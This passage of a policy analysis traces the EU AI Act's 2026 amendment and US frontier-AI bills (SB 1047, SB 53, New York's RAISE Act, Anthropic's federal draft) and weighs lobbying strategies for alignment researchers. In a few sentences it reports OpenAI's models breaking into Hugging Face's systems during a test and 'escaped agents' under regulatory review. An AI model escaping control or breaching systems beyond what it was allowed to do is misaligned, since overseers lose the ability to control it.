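The choice of machinery fits German influence well, because machine building is one of Germany's largest industries and producers of other goods had a similar complaint about duplication. But the presidency did not name the governments whose suggestions it had used. There was also a legal argument for starting with machinery, since the EU's 2023 machinery law already covers safety functions that use machine learning, which made the overlap with the Act more obvious than for most products. Both explanations may be right,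 with Germany pressing for the exemption and the existing law making it easier for others to accept.

The exemption is limited because the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for toys and lifts. Manufacturers mainly gained a single set of rules and another chance to influence the details. They will gain more if the Commission is late, because the Act's requirements no longer apply to their products in the meantime.

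Makers of the other products got a narrower definition of "safety component", which excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, and a procedure for removing duplicate duties. In April the Council wanted the Commission to remove these duties through implementing acts, but the final law uses delegated acts, which give Parliament a veto. Parliament won this change, but *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, still refers to implementing acts.

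### The ban that followed the Grok scandal

Around the turn of 2026, people on X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had not included a ban on this. By March 2026 both Parliament and the Council wanted one, and Agence Europe links the new ban to the scandal. This resembles what happened after ChatGPT's release, but this time lawmakers needed only months because they were already considering a suitable bill.

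Hardly anyone was prepared to defend the practice in public, which is enough to explain why both institutions acted, even without pressure from campaign groups. Groups that work on abuse against women and children may still have influenced the details. The Council's note records agreement on the principle and concern about drafting the ban narrowly.

A ban on software designed to undress people would have missed Grok, a general chatbot. The law therefore covers both systems whose intended purpose is to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, where the provider of the latter has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Users break the law only if they use a system to produce such material.

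The second case applies regardless of intended purpose and holds providers responsible for foreseeable misuse, as the Future of Life Institute had asked in 2021. The scandal made the need for such a clause obvious, so the match with the institute's request is not good evidence of its influence.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A recital protects people who generate child abuse material to test a system's safeguards, but only where national law gives them a defence.

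### Why the dates for general-purpose models stayed

The amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers' duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as planned. The European companies behind the July 2025 letter had wanted these duties paused, and the US mission had pushed for a wider pause.

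The duties were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, so it was too late to postpone their start. The Commission could still have proposed a later start for fines, but it did not. A plausible reason is that it wanted to avoid appearing to give in to Washington, although it was willing to postpone the high-risk duties under the same pressure.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models cannot be the reason, because it happened in July 2026, after Parliament and the Council had approved the amendment. The breach would have made a pause much harder to defend, but by then nobody needed to defend one.

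The most convincing explanation is that the Code existed. The official case for delaying the high-risk duties was that companies lacked standards to follow, but developers of general-purpose models had a detailed text, and nearly all the leading developers had signed it. Draghi drew the same contrast in his September speech, saying that the codes signed by most major developers had clarified their responsibilities and that the next stage was the problem.

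If this is right, the drafters' most important achievement may have been finishing before August 2025. A stricter Code that arrived a year late would have given companies and the US government the same argument that worked for high-risk systems. That makes the concessions in the third draft look somewhat better, though nobody can know whether a tougher text would have taken longer or lost more signatures.

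### Changes for model developers

The amendment did change a few other rules that affect these companies. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most products, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. Parliament had wanted national authorities to be able to act if the AI Office did not. Under the final text, they can only ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to reply. This suits large developers, which would rather deal with one regulator than with 27, but the Commission itself proposed it.

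Another change strengthens a duty that US companies had resisted since 2022. When a company turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the company technical access for testing. The amendment added fines for providers that do not cooperate. Providers can still avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. The French articles of 2022 contained a similar opt-out.

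The third change weakens the Commission's position on the Code. The amended Article 56(6) removes its power under the 2024 Act to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to threaten companies with this power, since using it would have made the Code the standard for judging even those that had not signed. The Commission now has to persuade companies like Meta case by case, or use its enforcement powers.

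### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

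The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the systemic risk tier, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these developers received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He found officials "very cooperative" before August, but infers from the requests that officials now expect companies to have their paperwork ready, whether or not they signed the Code. Stanciuc reports that by 6 December the AI Office had announced no fines and was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their escaped agents.

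Outsiders can now try to influence how officials apply the rules. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. An employee's report of a concealed incident through one of these channels may have more effect than another position paper.

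Staffing limits enforcement more than legal powers do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no money. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

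## What the record implies for alignment researchers' policy strategy

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Some also try to change AI law, and the history of the AI Act suggests at least five ways to do so. American bills allow a better test of some of these strategies than the Act does, because outsiders' dated letters and the next version of a bill are sometimes both public.

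### Five strategies

| Strategy | Who has used it | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Point out a gap early | Future of Life Institute and Cambridge academics, August 2021 | Drafts move in the requested direction before any public shock |
| Supply measurable definitions and ready wording | Markus Anderljung and his co-authors; Anthropic | Distinctive words or numbers from a proposal appear in the next draft |
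| Work through national governments | Mistral and Aleph Alpha | A ministry changes its position after a meeting and defends the new one in negotiations |
| Help draft codes and standards | Yoshua Bengio and other experts on the Code of Practice | The drafters include a duty that lawmakers had dropped |
| Campaign in public | Future of Life Institute; rights organisations | Decision-makers who had ignored private requests give way after public criticism |

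Risto Uuk argues for early warnings because, in his account, critics had found the gap long before ChatGPT made it urgent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends working closely on the text of bills. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he described the company's approach in a December 2026 post as pushing for the strictest politically achievable rules.

The best argument for working through governments comes from Wang's thesis, which found that two start-ups did better this way than much larger companies did in Parliament. Researchers would struggle to copy them, because Mistral could offer France a national champion and a research institute has nothing comparable. Researchers would also need an invitation to help draft a code, because the Commission chose the experts.

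The strategies overlap, so a success is rarely evidence for only one of them. For example, when the Future of Life Institute published draft articles in 2022, it both acted early and offered wording that was ready to use.

### One letter and the next version of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing catastrophes such as a mass-casualty attack. The state could have sued a developer whose plan was inadequate, even if no harm had yet occurred.

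On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the committee that was about to consider SB 1047, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made the changes it listed. It wanted developers to write their own plans, with the state enforcing little beyond honesty about them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes clause by clause. Calvin was then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.

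| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Bill after the August amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the quality of a developer's plan count in deciding whether it took "reasonable care" | Added | Met |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and models | Dropped | Met |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped | Met |
| Stop expecting developers to specify every test before training | Developers record tests before deployment instead | Largely met |
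| Before any harm, penalise only missing or misdescribed plans and imminent risks | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but earlier court orders possible | Largely met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency | Partly met |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Threshold of $10 million | Partly met |
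| Publish plans instead of filing them with the state | Publish them and also send them to the Attorney General | Partly met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to reports about the safety plan | Contractors' duties reduced, broad protection kept | Mostly refused |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours | Refused |

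On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which roughly matches the table. Wiener confirmed that Anthropic's requests had influenced the bill, saying "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*.

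This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for almost any clause of the AI Act. Anthropic's request came before the changes, the two match on many separate points, and Wiener, who made the changes, named the company. But Wiener had a reason to advertise the connection, since a leading developer's support would help his bill. Other people had also wanted some of the changes. Calvin attributes the end of uniform pricing to start-ups as well as larger companies, and says Wiener added the fine-tuning threshold to protect open-source developers. The clause on reasonable care is probably the best candidate for a change Anthropic caused, because it was the most distinctive part of the company's proposal.

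Wiener conceded mostly on how the state would enforce the bill. The requests he refused would have reduced what the state could learn from companies, their staff and their cloud providers.

Amodei says he personally sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor and wrote most of the letter, which Anthropic's state policy lead signed. He also says he phoned the governor. He had judged a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei is the only source for his personal role, but the letter confirms that the company proposed a different structure.

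### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This second objection was close to the European Commission's 2021 position that the law should regulate uses of AI, not models.

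Newsom was also under heavy pressure. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports strong resistance to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. Some of his fellow Democrats in Congress also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to him on 15 August, and four days later told the Assembly's speaker that the amended bill still had "substantial problems".

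A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This suggests that size was not his main objection to the earlier bill, though he may have changed his mind in the meantime. He more likely objected to the weight of its duties, which were much heavier than those in SB 53, or to the opposition they caused.

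Anthropic's amendments changed the bill's text, but the bill still failed. Even after the changes, Anthropic gave it only modest support. In its August letter, the company said it believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

### From the governor's experts to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts, including the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, to recommend what California should do. In their final report, they called for "requirements on industry to publish information about their systems", according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. Wiener's office said the report had heavily influenced the amendments to his next bill, SB 53.

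The sponsor's statement is good evidence of the report's influence, but it was also tactically useful, because Newsom had commissioned the report and would find it harder to veto a bill based on it. The idea of publishing safety plans also predated the report. SB 1047 had contained it, and Anthropic had called it essential in August 2024. The experts probably mattered most by making the idea acceptable to the governor.

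SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and it bars them from retaliating against employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

SB 53 resembles two of the three parts of the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Developers publish plans they write themselves, and the state mainly enforces disclosure. The law left out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. It also gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, the same figure Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. No known document connects the two deadlines, and 15 days is common enough that the match is only weak evidence of influence.

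### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She first proposed replacing the whole text with California's, almost word for word. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

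She signed the bill that December on the condition that legislators rewrite it. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," she wrote, in a statement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The rewritten law followed in March 2026.

| | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | California's SB 53, the governor's opening offer | Amended in March 2026 |
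|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Large developers, defined by | Spending on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
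| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office that can write further rules, a power California's regulator lacks. They lost the release ban and the audits. The amended law is weaker on whistleblowers than either text it came from.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) quotes Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, as saying that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York did go beyond California on some points, but without SB 53, Hochul would have had no finished, weaker law to substitute for his bill. A modest law in one state can make it easier both to pass a law in the next state and to weaken a stronger bill there.

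### The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

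*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft bill's terms and the reaction to them. The draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The expected harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

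Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out that evaluators would need no licence, so they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, who had catalogued the SB 1047 amendments and now worked for the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

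Anthropic promised within four days to rewrite the preemption clause, saying its wording was "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the new version would make clearer that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended requiring a court to approve any block. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block first and argue in court afterwards.

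In December Amodei called the preemption wording too broad and admitted that he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He may be describing his intentions accurately, but congressional staff who receive finished clauses from a leading developer can use them whether or not its chief executive has read them.

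Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the draft's risk thresholds directly from California law. So the federal draft started from SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage, which California had already loosened from the $500 million in SB 1047.

### How the strategies fared in the United States

Giving lawmakers ready-to-use wording is the tactic with the best evidence. Anthropic's letter changed SB 1047, and Hochul reused California's text nearly verbatim. But getting wording adopted does not make the law a good one, and a group that drafts a compromise should expect others to treat it as the group's full demand.

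The bills also support one form of working through governments. In both states the governor had more influence over the final result than the legislature's votes would suggest, and in New York the industry's lobbying seems to have worked mainly through her. Researchers who had persuaded only the sponsors would have lost much of their work. Newsom's expert group was a better route because it gave researchers a hearing with the person who could veto the bill, though they needed an invitation, as they did with the Code of Practice.

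The evidence for early work is mixed. SB 1047 failed, but its requirement to publish safety plans became law a year later, so work on a failed bill can still influence later legislation.

Public criticism of the leaked draft got one of the fastest responses in the record, though from a company rather than lawmakers. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so criticism from safety advocates is unusually damaging to it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the company's long-standing argument that leading on AI gives it a say in Washington policy discussions, and thinks the draft makes that argument unconvincing. The same criticism would probably have less effect on a company without that reputation.

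### The case against heavy investment in lawmaking

Law can lag behind the technology. In July 2024 Anthropic argued that safety practices were too new for the state to prescribe, and it opposed most enforcement before harm occurred. In August 2024 it wrote that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. By December 2026 Amodei supported mandatory testing and audits, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI, and rules that could stop a release. A law written around Anthropic's July 2024 position would already be too weak by the company's own later standards. One answer is to let an agency update the details, as New York has done, but that works only if the agency acts. The European Commission has not changed its computing threshold since 2023.

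Lawmakers can also weaken or repeal provisions after passing them. New York's legislators passed an audit requirement in June 2025 and repealed it nine months later. The White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, which could override California's and New York's. In the EU, the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid. Reversals are usually partial, and New York kept the 72-hour deadline, but researchers who stop paying attention once a bill passes may lose most of what they won.

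Safety arguments may also serve incumbents. Critics of Amodei's December post accused him of promoting strict rules to hold back open-source competitors. The state laws are weak evidence for this, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The federal draft is stronger evidence, because it would have replaced some state rules with evaluations that developers pay for. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical safety claims can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

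Financial ties can damage researchers' credibility. Amodei's post, in which he also said that Anthropic had funded opponents of an anti-regulation group, drew nearly 1.9 million views and many complaints that a private company was designing the law. Researchers who work for a developer or take its money can expect some of the same suspicion, even when their arguments are sound. Disclosing the money helps, especially if others can check the evidence themselves.

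These are good reasons for most alignment researchers to keep doing research, but weaker reasons for the field to ignore law altogether. Developers will keep lobbying whether or not researchers get involved. A few people who follow a bill closely can probably achieve more than many who sign a letter about it.

### Rights advocates' criticism

Some campaigners think safety groups distract lawmakers from people whom AI already harms. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, said SB 1047 was meant to prevent *Terminator 2* from coming true and targeted systems "that haven't been invented yet". Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made a more serious version of this argument in the 2023 AI Now brief.

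The Code of Practice gives this criticism some support. The final text requires developers to assess three risks that safety researchers commonly raise, but lets each developer decide whether to assess discrimination. Lawmakers have limited time, and requiring developers to assess the risk of biological weapons does not help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program.

Anthropic replied in its letter to Newsom that markets are least likely to address catastrophic risks on their own. Loss of control has also been harder to call imaginary since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, though a break-in is far from a catastrophe. Attention to catastrophic risks also does not always displace attention to known ones. Newsom wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

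The two groups also both want outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and access to information, which are useful against both discrimination and catastrophe. New York's legislators gave up the audits and the whistleblower protections, and a joint campaign to keep them would have fit either group's priorities.

### What researchers can offer that lobbyists cannot

Companies do not supply the most evidence in written comments to US federal agencies, even though they know the most about their own models. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information, and extracted the sources each one cited.

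In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies and about eight times as many research articles. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies. Companies cited mostly websites. About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, so researchers can submit useful work before a journal publishes it.

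Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but 38 commenters accounted for more than half of it. A comment that mainly cites its own organisation's papers gives a regulator a narrower view than its long reference list suggests. Safety institutes that publish a lot should probably watch for this in their own comments.

Tran and colleagues did not measure influence, which is different from supplying evidence. Some earlier studies they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. In another, Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Still, respondents to a survey of 115 former officials of the US environmental regulator valued comments with data and technical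 recommendations, which researchers are well placed to provide.

Alignment researchers can probably contribute most by measuring things that would settle disputes between interested parties. For example, Anthropic told California that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them. It was speaking from experience, but it also had an interest in the answer. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, so researchers could compare how developers cope with each deadline.

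People inside AI companies can offer testimony that legislators have more reason to believe than the same claim from an outside lobbyist. For example, a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quotes an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

### How far these cases support general advice

The AI Act is one law, and the four American texts are closer to one case observed at several stages than to four separate cases. Wiener wrote both California bills, New York copied much of the second, and Anthropic took its federal thresholds from California.

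Relying on surviving documents also makes lobbying by letter look more effective than lobbying by phone. Anyone can check Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 because its letter is public, while most of what technology companies told Hochul is not. Amodei says that Anthropic went on to push for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states and played a key role in Illinois, but these claims can't be confirmed without the letters and drafts.

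The institutions also differ. One governor can veto a bill in California, while blocking the AI Act would have taken several governments. American sponsors put their names on amendments, which trilogue negotiators seldom do. A finding about giving lawmakers ready-made wording in Sacramento may therefore not hold in Brussels, and findings from either place are weak evidence about an international treaty.

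Advice about procedure probably applies elsewhere better than a ranking of the five strategies does. In both places, who had the final say over the text mattered, and outsiders who reached that person late had little effect. Anthropic's revised preemption clause may be the next good test, because once the company publishes it, anyone will be able to compare it with the objections of October 2026.
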